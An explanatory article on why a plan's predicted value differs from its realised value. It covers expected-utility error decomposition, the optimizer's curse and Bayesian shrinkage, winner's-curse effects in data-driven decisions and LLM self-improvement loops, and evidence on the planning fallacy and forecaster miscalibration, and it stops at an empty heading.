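# Foresight and hindsight evaluation of plans: why a plan's predicted value differs from its realised value

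## What are foresight and hindsight evaluations, and how can they differ?

A foresight evaluation is the value an agent assigns to a plan before carrying it out. A hindsight evaluation is the same agent's judgement of how good the plan was, made after experiencing the result. An agent is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a firm or a machine. A plan is any course of action open to the agent, from ordering a drink to investing someone's savings. The two evaluations often differ, and economists, psychologists, statisticians and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have studied why.

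A commenter drew the distinction in late November 2022, in the discussion under the AI researcher Alex Turner's essay *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022). One participant wanted to get better at evaluating plans, and another asked what "better" could mean, since people have no perfect statement of their own values to check against. The commenter replied that an agent has one method for estimating how good a plan will be and another for working out afterwards how good it was, and that the first overrates some plans when judged by the second. The comment gave two examples: an investor discovers that the chances of losing a client's money were much higher than they had seemed, and someone lets a friend talk him into trying coffee and finds it disgusting.

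These are different mistakes. The investor knew how bad a loss would be but misjudged how likely it was, whereas the coffee drinker knew he would drink a cup of coffee but misjudged what it would be like.

The commenter's phrase for the later judgement, "How good was it, really?", does not distinguish the plan's realised value from the agent's hindsight evaluation. The realised value is how good the plan's actual outcome is for the agent. The hindsight evaluation is the agent's opinion of that value, which can be wrong, for instance because memory is selective. Let $F$ be the foresight evaluation, $R$ the realised value and $H$ the hindsight evaluation. The gap is $F - R$, which is positive when the plan turns out worse than predicted, but the agent notices $F - H$. If $F$ is 85, $R$ is 70 and $H$ is 80, the gap is 15 and the agent thinks it is 5.

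### How a foresight evaluation adds up

Suppose the agent lists the possible outcomes of a plan, gives each outcome $i$ a probability $p_i$ on the assumption that the plan goes ahead, and gives it a value $v_i$. The foresight evaluation is then the sum of probability times value over all the outcomes:

$$F = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Decision theorists call this sum the plan's expected utility. "Utility" is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and "expected" means averaged, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The expected utility need not be a value the agent expects to get. For example, a fair coin toss for 100 or nothing has an expected value of 50, but the result is always 100 or 0. So even with a flawless forecast, the realised value of a risky choice will almost always be higher or lower than its expected value.

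The formula is an idealisation, since people rarely do the calculation explicitly, but it separates probabilities from values, which need different tests. The test for probabilities is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events to which a calibrated agent gives a 70% probability happen. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so an agent can be well calibrated and still misjudge nearly every individual plan. The test for values is to compare the value the agent assigned to an outcome with how good that outcome turned out to be.

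### Splitting the gap

Now let $q_i$ be the true chance of outcome $i$ and $w_i$ its true value to the agent, and let $k$ be the outcome that actually occurs, so that $R = w_k$. The gap divides exactly into three terms:

$$F - R = \underbrace{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,v_i}_{\text{likelihood error}} + \underbrace{\sum_i q_i\,(v_i - w_i)}_{\text{taste error}} + \underbrace{\sum_i q_i w_i - w_k}_{\text{luck}}$$

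The luck term is negative when things go better than the true average, since good luck shrinks a disappointment.

For example, an agent might give a plan a 90% chance of success, and value success at 100 and failure at −50. Its foresight evaluation is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. But the true chance of success is only 60%, which would give an evaluation of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. Success is also less enjoyable than the agent imagined, and is worth 70 instead of 100. With both numbers corrected, the evaluation is 0.6 × 70 − 0.4 × 50 = 22, so the foresight evaluation was 63 too high.

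The plan then succeeds and yields 70, only 15 less than predicted. The forecast was very bad, 63 too high, but good luck added 48 (the difference between 70 and 22) and hid most of the error. If the same plan had failed, the gap would have been 135, made up of the same 63 of error and 72 of bad luck.

How the 63 divides between likelihood error and taste error depends on which error one corrects first, as the four possible evaluations show.

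| | Success worth 100 | Success worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success | 85 | 58 |
| 60% chance of success | 40 | 22 |

Correcting the probability first (down the left column, then across) attributes 45 points to likelihood and 18 to taste, as in the formula above. Correcting the value first (across the top row, then down) attributes 27 to taste and 36 to likelihood. Neither order is the right one. They differ by 9 points, the product of the two mistakes (0.3 too much probability times 30 too much value), which arise only because the agent made both mistakes at once. One can report these points separately, giving 36 for likelihood, 18 for taste and 9 for the combination, or split them equally between the two mistakes. Because "the share due to overconfidence" depends on the method of accounting, one shouldn't quote it as a fact about the plan alone.

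The boundary between error and luck isn't fixed either. For a plan that happens once, "the true chance" most sensibly means the probability that a well-informed and calibrated forecaster would have given, using what the agent could have known at the time. If the forecaster is allowed more information, the boundary moves. A forecaster who knew the plan would succeed would put the chance at 100%, and by that standard luck explains none of the gap. The agent was 15 points too pessimistic about success and 30 points too optimistic about enjoying it, which again makes a gap of 15. People who disagree about whether a failure was bad luck or bad judgement may agree on everything that happened and differ only about what the agent could have found out beforehand.

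### Two causes the formula leaves out

The sum includes only the outcomes that the agent listed, so an outcome the agent didn't think of has, in effect, a probability of zero. Suppose the plan above also carries a 5% chance of a disaster worth −400. Its true expected value is then 0.95 × 22 − 0.05 × 400, or 0.9, so a plan that seemed mildly worth doing is worth almost nothing. Omitting an outcome could be classed as a likelihood error, since zero is the wrong probability, but it needs a different remedy. An investor who worries about overconfidence can revise the chance of a falling market, but revising the probabilities of listed outcomes won't add the possibility that the fund manager is a fraud.

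The formula also omits changes in taste. It gives each outcome a single true value $w_i$, which assumes that the agent's tastes stay the same, but some plans change them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, a paper on what economists mean by utility, point out that people learn to like coffee or chili peppers, lose their taste for rich desserts or acquire a passion for opera. If success is worth 100 by the tastes the agent had when choosing and 70 by the tastes the plan produces, calling the difference a taste error assumes that the later tastes are the right standard. We can't determine from these values alone whether the later tastes should take priority.

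### Why one disappointment proves little

Two agents might evaluate the plan from the worked example, one correctly at 22 and the other, making both mistakes, at 85. The plan fails four times in ten, which leaves the first agent with a gap of 72 between predicted and realised value. When it succeeds, as it does six times in ten, the second agent's gap is only 15. Anyone who judged each agent by a single result could easily conclude that the second was the better forecaster. The investor in the forum example has the same problem. A loss could mean that the investment was riskier than it looked, but a loss would also sometimes occur if the risk was small and the estimate was right.

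Averaging the gap over many plans reveals the forecasting error better than a single result does, because the luck averages out and leaves the error. Over many plans like this one, the careless agent's average gap approaches 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 135 = 63, exactly the size of the forecasting error. The plan's result varies around its true average with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 59, nearly as large as the error itself, so you can learn very little from one trial. Across $n$ independent plans, the standard deviation of the average falls to about $59/\sqrt{n}$, which is 12 for 25 plans and 6 for 100, so an average error of 63 is very hard to miss after 25 plans.

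That calculation assumes the plans are independent. Twenty-five investments that all fall in one market crash are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty-five. The selection of plans also affects the average, because agents carry out the plans they rated highest, and those tend to fall short of their ratings even when every estimate is unbiased. This is called the optimizer's curse. A positive average gap over chosen plans is therefore good evidence that something inflated the forecasts of those plans, but much weaker evidence that the agent is generally optimistic.

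An agent who records probabilities and values separately learns more, and learns some of it sooner. In the worked example, the agent expected success to be worth 100 and found it worth 70. The agent can see that shortfall of 30 after one success, provided they wrote down the 100 and can tell how good the success really is. One success doesn't reveal the mistake about probability, because someone who said 90% wouldHave expected to succeed. Detecting that mistake takes a run of similar forecasts. If 25 plans each had a stated 90% chance of success and 15 succeeded, that is 7.5 fewer successes than calibrated forecasts would predict, a gap of about five standard deviations. So the coffee drinker has good reason to trust what one cup shows about that cup, while the investor needs a track record.

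### Predicted, experienced and remembered utility

All this assumes that an outcome has a value to the agent apart from the value the agent gave it when choosing. Much of modern economics does not assume this. According to Kahneman and colleagues, Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, and later economists came to use it for the weight an outcome carries in a decision, which they infer from people's choices. Kahneman and colleagues call this decision utility. If this is the only notion of utility available, then ordering the coffee shows that it was worth ordering, whatever the drinker finds out at the first sip, and the claim that people maximise their utility cannot be tested.

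To show that the two notions differ, they imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is again indifferent between them. The toasters have equal decision utility, but one is worse to use. His case is also an extreme failure of hindsight evaluation, because he makes the same taste error every day and can't remember the shock to correct it.

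Three of their terms fit the notation above. Predicted utility is how good a person expects an experience to be, experienced utility is how good it is while it lasts, and remembered utility is how good the person later recalls it being. (Kahneman and colleagues use "experienced utility" more broadly to include remembered utility, but the narrower sense isolates the error.) For a plan whose only purpose is an experience, the $v_i$ are predicted utilities, the $w_i$ are experienced utilities, and the hindsight evaluation is based on remembered utility. The taste error for a given outcome is predicted minus experienced utility.

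Experiences last over time, so measuring experienced utility requires a rule for adding up moments. Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, the pleasure or displeasure of a single moment, which a researcher can get from immediate reports or bodily signs. They then set conditions that a total should meet. Adding neutral time doesn't change the total, improving a moment never lowers it, and replacing part of an episode with a better part raises it, whatever comes before or after. They prove that a total meeting these conditions must rank episodes by an integral over time, in effect the area under the curve of instant utility once each moment is on a suitable scale. On such a scale, an evening with two hours at +3 and half an hour at −4 has a total of 6 − 2 = 4.

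The order of the moments therefore makes no difference. An evening that starts badly and ends well has the same total as one that starts well and ends badly, if both contain the same amount of time at each level. The condition about replacing parts may seem false, since a long afternoon walk is much less appealing after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the walk's instant utility already includes the effect of the tennis. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, reviews the axioms and finds philosophical problems with both separability (the independence of one stretch of time from another) and time neutrality. Anyone who thinks a life that gets better is preferable to one with the same moments in reverse will want a different measure of realised value.

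Realised value includes more than experience. Losing their savings is bad for the client even before they hear about it, though a record of everyone's feelings up to that point would not show the loss. Kahneman and colleagues accept a similar limit, applying their theory only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard. Their theory therefore covers the cup of coffee well enough but the investment only in part.

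## Why does the plan that looks best tend to disappoint?

The optimizer's curse arises even when the agent's estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. A plan can get a high estimate because it is good or because the agent happened to overrate it, so choosing the plan with the highest estimate favours overrated plans as well as good ones. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*.

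The idea of the optimizer's curse is older than its name. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser (2011) calls realised value minus estimated value "postdecision surprise", a term from a 1984 paper by Harrison and March, who studied decisions in organisations. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. If several companies estimate the value of the same oil field, the highest bidder is probably one that overestimated it. Many researchers now use "winner's curse" for both effects.

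### Deriving the curse

Let $\mu_i$ be the true expected value of option $i$, the figure an analyst with unlimited time would calculate, and let $V_i$ be the agent's foresight evaluation of it. Each $V_i$ equals $\mu_i$ plus an error that averages zero. Luck also affects the realised value, but its effect averages zero, so we can compare $V_i$ with $\mu_i$ directly. Call the option with the highest estimate $c$, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value $b$, for best.

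The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because otherwise the agent would have chosen the best option. The best option's estimate averages $\mu_b$, and no option is truly worth more than $\mu_b$. Therefore

$$E[V_c] \;\ge\; E[V_b] = \mu_b \;\ge\; E[\mu_c].$$

On average, the chosen option's estimated value is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher if estimation errors ever change which option ranks first.

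The gap has two parts:

$$V_c - \mu_c = (V_c - \mu_b) + (\mu_b - \mu_c)$$

In *Valuing Winners*, a paper about choosing between treatments after an experiment, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) divide the gap between the winning estimate and the chosen option's true value into two parts, because the parts matter for different purposes. The first, $V_c - \mu_b$, is how far the winning estimate exceeds the best option's true value. The second, $\mu_b - \mu_c$, is regret, the value the agent loses by choosing the wrong option.

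Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth exactly 0, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is negative only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The distance between any two estimates averages $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13. Among any three numbers, the largest distance equals the sum of the other two, so the range from lowest to highest is half the sum of all three distances and averages 1.5 × 1.13 = 1.69. Because the errors are symmetric around 0, the highest estimate averages half of that, so on average the agent expects 0.85 from an option worth 0.

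For $n$ options of this kind, the average winning estimate is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that an estimate falls below $x$. Any of the $n$ options can have the estimate $x$, and it wins if the other $n-1$ are lower.

| Number of options, all worth 0 | Average estimate of the winner |
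|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The disappointment grows in proportion to the noise but only slowly with the number of options $n$, never exceeding $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. An agent with 100 options could reduce it from 2.51 to 1.54 by discarding ninety of them at random, or to about 1.26 by halving the noise in its estimates. The disappointment grows faster with the number of options when extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, which matters for an agent that searches through every plan it could carry out.

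Options usually differ in true value, which weakens the curse, because a truly good option can rank first without being overestimated. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the following figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
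|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper printed much lower figures, such as 0.22 at a spacing of 1.0, because of a simulation error. Those figures closely match the winning estimate minus the best option's value, which leaves out regret. At a spacing of 1.0, the winning estimate is about 0.22 higher than the best option's value, and the agent loses another 0.32 on average by sometimes choosing a worse option.

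The curse makes the estimate of the chosen option's value too optimistic, as Gelman (2026) emphasises in *The optimizer's curse*, but it doesn't imply that the agent chose badly. When all three options were worth 0, no other choice would have been better, though the agent would have been wrong to spend 0.85 on its chosen option because of the estimate.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the option's value. Before the analysis, the agent has some idea of what options like these are usually worth. Statisticians call this a prior. If the prior is a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimate's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, then the probability of a true value $\mu$ given the estimate $V$ is proportional to

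$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(V-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $(m-\mu)/\tau^2 + (V-\mu)/\sigma^2 = 0$, and therefore

$$\hat{\mu} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

The revised estimate $\hat{\mu}$ lies between the prior mean and the original estimate. The noisier the original estimate, the closer the revised one is to the prior mean. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

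Suppose the prior for each plan's value has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The first plan has an estimate of 10 with a noise standard deviation of 5, perhaps because it relies on untested technology. The second has an estimate of 6 with a noise standard deviation of 1. The first estimate shrinks to 10 × 9/34, about 2.6, and the second shrinks to 6 × 9/10 = 5.4. So the agent should choose the second plan, despite its lower original estimate. The first plan still has about a 16% chance of being better, but its original estimate would have to exceed 20 for the agent to choose it.

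When every option has the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinkage lowers expectations without changing the ranking. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay asked for a case in which the correction changes the decision, and another replied with an example involving ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. Each of the other nine labels is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest of those nine labels is 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins. Among nine such labels, the largest overstatement averages about 12 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the better choice.

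### Why a correct prior removes the curse

An unbiased estimate and a shrunken estimate are right on average in different senses. If we fix an option's true value and repeat the analysis many times, the unbiased estimates average out to that true value. But an agent making a decision knows the estimates and doesn't know the true values, so it needs the average true value of options with those estimates, which is the shrunken estimate.

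The choice depends only on the estimates, so an agent that has already taken all of them into account learns nothing more about an option's value from seeing that it was chosen. In symbols, $\hat{\mu}_c = E[\mu_c \mid V_1,\dots,V_n]$ whatever the estimates are, so the average of $\hat{\mu}_c - \mu_c$ is zero. This is closely related to the reflection principle, the rule that present belief should equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold later.

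The argument does not depend on the number of options. For example, suppose 100 options have true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate has noise of standard deviation 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Shrinkage halves every estimate, so the agent expects the option with the highest estimate to be worth 1.77 on average, which matches its average true value.

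### What if the prior is wrong?

Several commenters on Muehlhauser's essay objected that the prior is also a guess, so the correction only replaces one set of fallible estimates with another. We can test this objection by giving the agent a wrong prior in the same example. In each row below, the agent correctly assumes that the true values have a mean of 0 but assumes a different spread.

| Assumed standard deviation of true values | Expected value of the winner | Average true value | Gap |
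|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (no shrinkage) | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 1.77 | 1.42 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.77 | −1.06 |

The objection is partly right, because an agent that assumes too wide a spread removes only a fifth of the disappointment, and one that assumes too narrow a spread becomes too pessimistic. But taking every estimate at face value also involves a guess. It gives the same answer as a prior on which enormous values are as likely as ordinary ones, which is rarely a sensible belief about plans.

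The choice of plan can also be less sensitive to the prior than the forecast is. In the earlier example, the plan estimated at 6 is the better choice if the prior's standard deviation is below about 5.9. The agent assumed 3, so that plan would still be better if the true figure were nearly twice as large. The choice also depends on the prior mean, and the uncertain plan would be better if plans of this kind were typically worth more than about 4.3.

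An agent with many comparable options can estimate the spread of true values instead of guessing it. When the noise is independent of the true values, the variance (squared standard deviation) of the estimates equals the variance of the true values plus that of the noise. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the true values have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25-16} = 3$. Hierarchical Bayesian models use this idea, and Gelman describes a 2007 paper in which he, Rogard and Lu applied one to sequences of decisions. The method helps much less with a plan unlike any the agent has tried before, because the agent must still use judgement to set both the prior and the size of the noise.

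### Choosing the first option that is good enough

Satisficing, which means accepting the first option whose estimate passes some threshold, doesn't avoid the curse. Marks (2013) points out in *The Satisficer's Curse* that an agent will systematically overvalue any uncertain option it accepts because the estimate exceeded a threshold. An option the agent overrated is more likely to pass than an equally good one it underrated.

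Suppose all options are worth 0, the noise has standard deviation 1, and a satisficing agent accepts the first estimate above 1. About 16% of estimates pass, so the agent looks at about six options on average. The accepted estimate averages $\varphi(1)/(1-\Phi(1)) = 1.53$, so the disappointment is almost the same as from choosing the best of ten. But if an option is really worth 3, nearly all estimates of it exceed 1, and those that do overstate its value by only about 0.06 on average. Satisficing is therefore most disappointing when few options are really worth more than the threshold. This kind of selection may also partly explain why approved projects exceed their budgets.

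As before, the agent can correct for this by shrinking its estimates before it applies the threshold. If its prior and noise model are correct, the options it accepts will then be worth, on average, what it expects.

### When a second look repeats the error

The errors discussed so far are random, so a fresh estimate from new data would reveal them. Analysts often get one by splitting their data, using one part to choose a plan and the other to evaluate it. A plan chosen because its value was overestimated on the first part is no more likely than any other to be overestimated on the second. But some errors come from the estimation method and recur no matter how much new data one collects.

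Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied this problem using refugee resettlement in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. In 2018 a team led by Kirk Bansak proposed predicting each refugee's chance of finding work in each American city, then assigning refugees to cities to maximise predicted employment. The team estimated the benefit with the same predictions it had used to choose the assignments.

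Bastani and colleagues simulated a version in which no assignment could raise total expected employment. Personal characteristics and cities had additive effects on the chance of employment, and every city filled all its places, so the gain from sending one refugee to a better city was cancelled by the loss from sending another to a worse one. The researchers trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 250 groups of 1,000 refugees among 43 cities. With gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model the 2018 team had used, the standard evaluation showed employment gains of about 60%, even though the true gain was zero.

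Bastani and colleagues tried two other kinds of model, which overstated the gains by less, but they warn that the models' ranking changed under other simulation settings. They also tried inverse probability weighting, which uses only the refugees whom the historical assignment had sent to the recommended city and gives more weight to those whose assignment was less likely. This method is unbiased, but with 43 cities, so few refugees matched that its estimates were too noisy to be useful.

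Bastani and colleagues give an example, with no random noise, of how splitting the data can fail. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 as the dose increases to 99% of the maximum, then falls to 0 at the full dose. An analyst who fits a straight line through zero to evenly spread doses will get a slope of 99.5. The line fits very well overall, with a typical error below 6 points, but an analyst who relies on it will choose the full dose and predict a benefit of 99.5 when the true benefit is 0. A second analyst with separate data will fit the same line and confirm the prediction.

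A model can make a repeatable error even when it is flexible enough to represent the truth. Suppose speaking English helps refugees find work equally in cities A and B, but almost all past refugees went to B. It is then hard to tell from the data whether English helps in both cities or only in B. Analysts commonly use regularisation, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero to stop it from fitting noise. Here it splits the effect of English equally between a coefficient for both cities and one for B alone. The model therefore underestimates how much English matters in A and wrongly predicts that refugees with poor English would do better there. Models trained on separate samples make the same mistake.

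Shrinking the estimated value of each option towards a correct average removes the optimiser's curse. Regularisation is also a form of shrinkage, but it shrinks coefficients inside a model, which can raise the estimated value of some options. The optimisation then chooses those options, so regularisation can cause the same problem.

The failure of splitting is a mathematical result from these examples. The simulation tested a related check, which retrains the models on random resamples of the original data. For gradient-boosted trees, this reduced the false gains, but they remained large. Bastani and colleagues also found 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the evaluation relied on model predictions, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the decision and to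 evaluate it.

None of this proves the real refugee proposal was ineffective, since the researchers built the simulation so that no plan could work. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, replied with historical data. The original method had predicted that employment would rise from 33.7% by 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave a gain of 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. Two methods that combine weighting with model predictions gave 9.6 and 10.8 points. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse did not produce the original gains, and suggest that their models may have underestimated the differences between cities. The results make a large false gain less likely, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial overstatement.

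Correcting an estimate also doesn't improve the plan. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, therefore propose an algorithm that chooses a plan by trading off its expected gain against its chance of later passing a significance test on separate data. The plans most likely to pass tend to stay close to existing practice and offer a smaller but more certain improvement.

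### Repeated selection in self-improving language models

An agent that improves itself step by step selects many times. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, and the greedy rule kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test items, which was the same in every round. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems.

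Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each condition eight times in four combinations of model and task. They also scored the results on 600 separate items not used in the selection. With 16 test items, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the separate items. With 256 test items, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points. One lucky answer adds more than 6 points to a score on 16 items and 0.4 points to a score on 256.

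Some of the reported improvement was not real. On the banking task, greedy loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points, but their accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. GEPA, an existing program that searches for better instructions, had the same problem. With 16 items, its scores on the banking task showed an improvement of 18.8 points, but the real improvement was about 1.2 points.

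Most rewrites after the first made performance worse, so a stricter acceptance rule seems likely to help. Suppose rewrites change accuracy by −2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3. Under the shrinkage formula, a rule that accepts only rewrites with a positive expected gain would then require a measured gain of more than 4.5 points. Hu and Tang tested a more elaborate version of this rule, with a prior estimated from earlier pilot runs. They also tested a conventional significance test and a rule that chose a rewrite on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half.

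None of the three rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the shrinkage rule finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average and the confirmation rule 1.6 points below, though either difference could be chance. On the mathematics task, where the prior came from a single pilot run, the shrinkage rule did significantly worse statistically, by 5.7 points, which illustrates the objection about guessed priors. The significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on the question-classification task because it rejected too many useful changes.

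Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance did comparatively well because the rule may become stricter without anyone raising the threshold. Once a version has won with a lucky score, later versions have to beat that inflated score on the same items. Their experiments don't isolate this mechanism. They also used fairly small models and tested only changes to instructions, so the result may not hold for systems that rewrite their own code.

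A separate test corrected the reported gains more reliably than the acceptance rules improved the loops. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. With this test, the reported gains were no longer overstated on average, and their typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The test required a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred unused items.

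## How badly do people misjudge how likely outcomes are?

The optimizer's curse makes a chosen plan fall short of its predicted value even when the agent's estimates are unbiased. People's estimates are often biased as well. They can make a forecast too favourable, set too narrow a range of likely results, or leave out a possible outcome.

Suppose a builder will earn 100 for a job, minus 15 for every week the job runs past week 10. Finishing early earns nothing extra. The job is equally likely to take 6, 10 or 14 weeks, so the builder earns 100, 100 or 40, and the plan is worth 80 on average. The table gives the builder's foresight evaluation under different beliefs about how long the job will take.

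| Builder's belief | Durations in weeks, equally likely | Foresight evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 10, 14 | 80 |
| Three weeks too favourable | 3, 7, 11 | 95 |
| Range half as wide as it should be | 8, 10, 12 | 90 |
| Both mistakes | 5, 7, 9 | 100 |

Overlooking an outcome can inflate the evaluation by about as much. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that contaminated soil turns the job into a loss of 200. A builder who gets everything else right but doesn't think of the soil overrates the plan by 14.

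The narrow range raises the evaluation only because the builder loses money by finishing late but gains nothing by finishing early. If the builder also gained 15 for each week saved, good and bad surprises would cancel out and the narrow range would make no difference. For a plan with limited losses and large possible gains, such as buying a cheap stake in a new company, a narrow range makes the plan look worse than it is.

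### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people are confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student predicted when they would submit, and when they would do so if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

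| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, and even that figure is too low because it leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. About half the students took longer than their worst-case forecasts, which should hardly ever happen. Their forecasts were therefore too favourable and their ranges too narrow. The forecasts were still very informative, since students who predicted later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77).

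In another study, 104 students made predictions about everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average they were 74% sure of finishing their academic tasks on time, but they finished only 37% of them on time. For other tasks they were 70% sure and finished 43% on time. Buehler and colleagues told some students that they would check the predictions for accuracy. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest, which suggests that the students weren't exaggerating to make a good impression.

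Buehler and colleagues argue that the bias arises because people make predictions by imagining themselves carrying out the task step by step, without considering how long similar tasks took. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project and how it would progress. Only 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% about past problems.

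People can also remember a past delay but treat it as irrelevant to their next prediction. Students explaining why they had once finished late gave more temporary and task-specific causes than they gave for a friend's lateness. For example, an academic who got no work done on a weekend when the in-laws visited may expect to finish everything on a weekend without visitors, although something else could easily interrupt.

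The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the bias. Students who mentioned past experiences were not significantly more likely to finish on time, but too few mentioned them for a good test. In an experiment with a computer assignment, students who recalled similar assignments just before predicting were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when students also described how this assignment could take as long as usual. Buehler and colleagues point out that imagining any gloomier story might have had the same effect.

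Later research has found the same bias in many other settings. *Backward planning*, a paper on whether people predict better when they plan a task from end to beginning, lists studies in which people underestimated how long personal, academic and work tasks would take.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Chief financial officers (CFOs), who manage companies' money, have to make forecasts regularly, whereas students may have little practice. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveyed American CFOs every quarter from 2001 to 2011 and collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the stock market's return over the next year. Each CFO gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time. It did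 so 36.3% of the time overall, and only 59% even in the calmest quarters.

The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. Historically, the middle 80% of yearly returns spans 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of CFOs gave a range wider than that. If returns follow a bell curve with the historical spread, a 14.5-point range centred on the average would contain about 34% of returns. So the ranges were narrow enough to explain the misses, even if the CFOs were not optimistic about the market.

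The 13,300 forecasts concerned only 40 overlapping one-year periods, some of them during the 2008 financial crisis, so the number of independent tests is much smaller. The comparison with historical returns depends less on that one decade. Ben-David and colleagues also cite a study by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki that used 50 years of survey data and found similar miscalibration among Japanese chief executives.

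A newer study, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), followed individual CFOs through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years to see whether they learned from their mistakes. When the market return fell outside a CFO's range, the CFO afterwards widened the range by about 7.5 percentage points, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Benefits Canada, a trade publication. Good calibration would have required widening it by another 23.1 points. Even the CFOs with the longest track records did not become well calibrated. Boutros and colleagues suggest that the CFOs' strong initial beliefs slowed their learning. Someone who is sure that the market rarely moves much will tend to treat a large movement as a fluke.

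Forecasting a narrow range matters most for a company with a lot of debt, which is in a position like the builder's. A very bad year can bankrupt it, and an equally good year isn't worth enough to make up for that. Ben-David and colleagues found that CFOs who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects, and that their companies tended to invest and borrow more. The data don't establish that the narrow ranges caused the borrowing.

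### Cost overruns and benefit shortfalls

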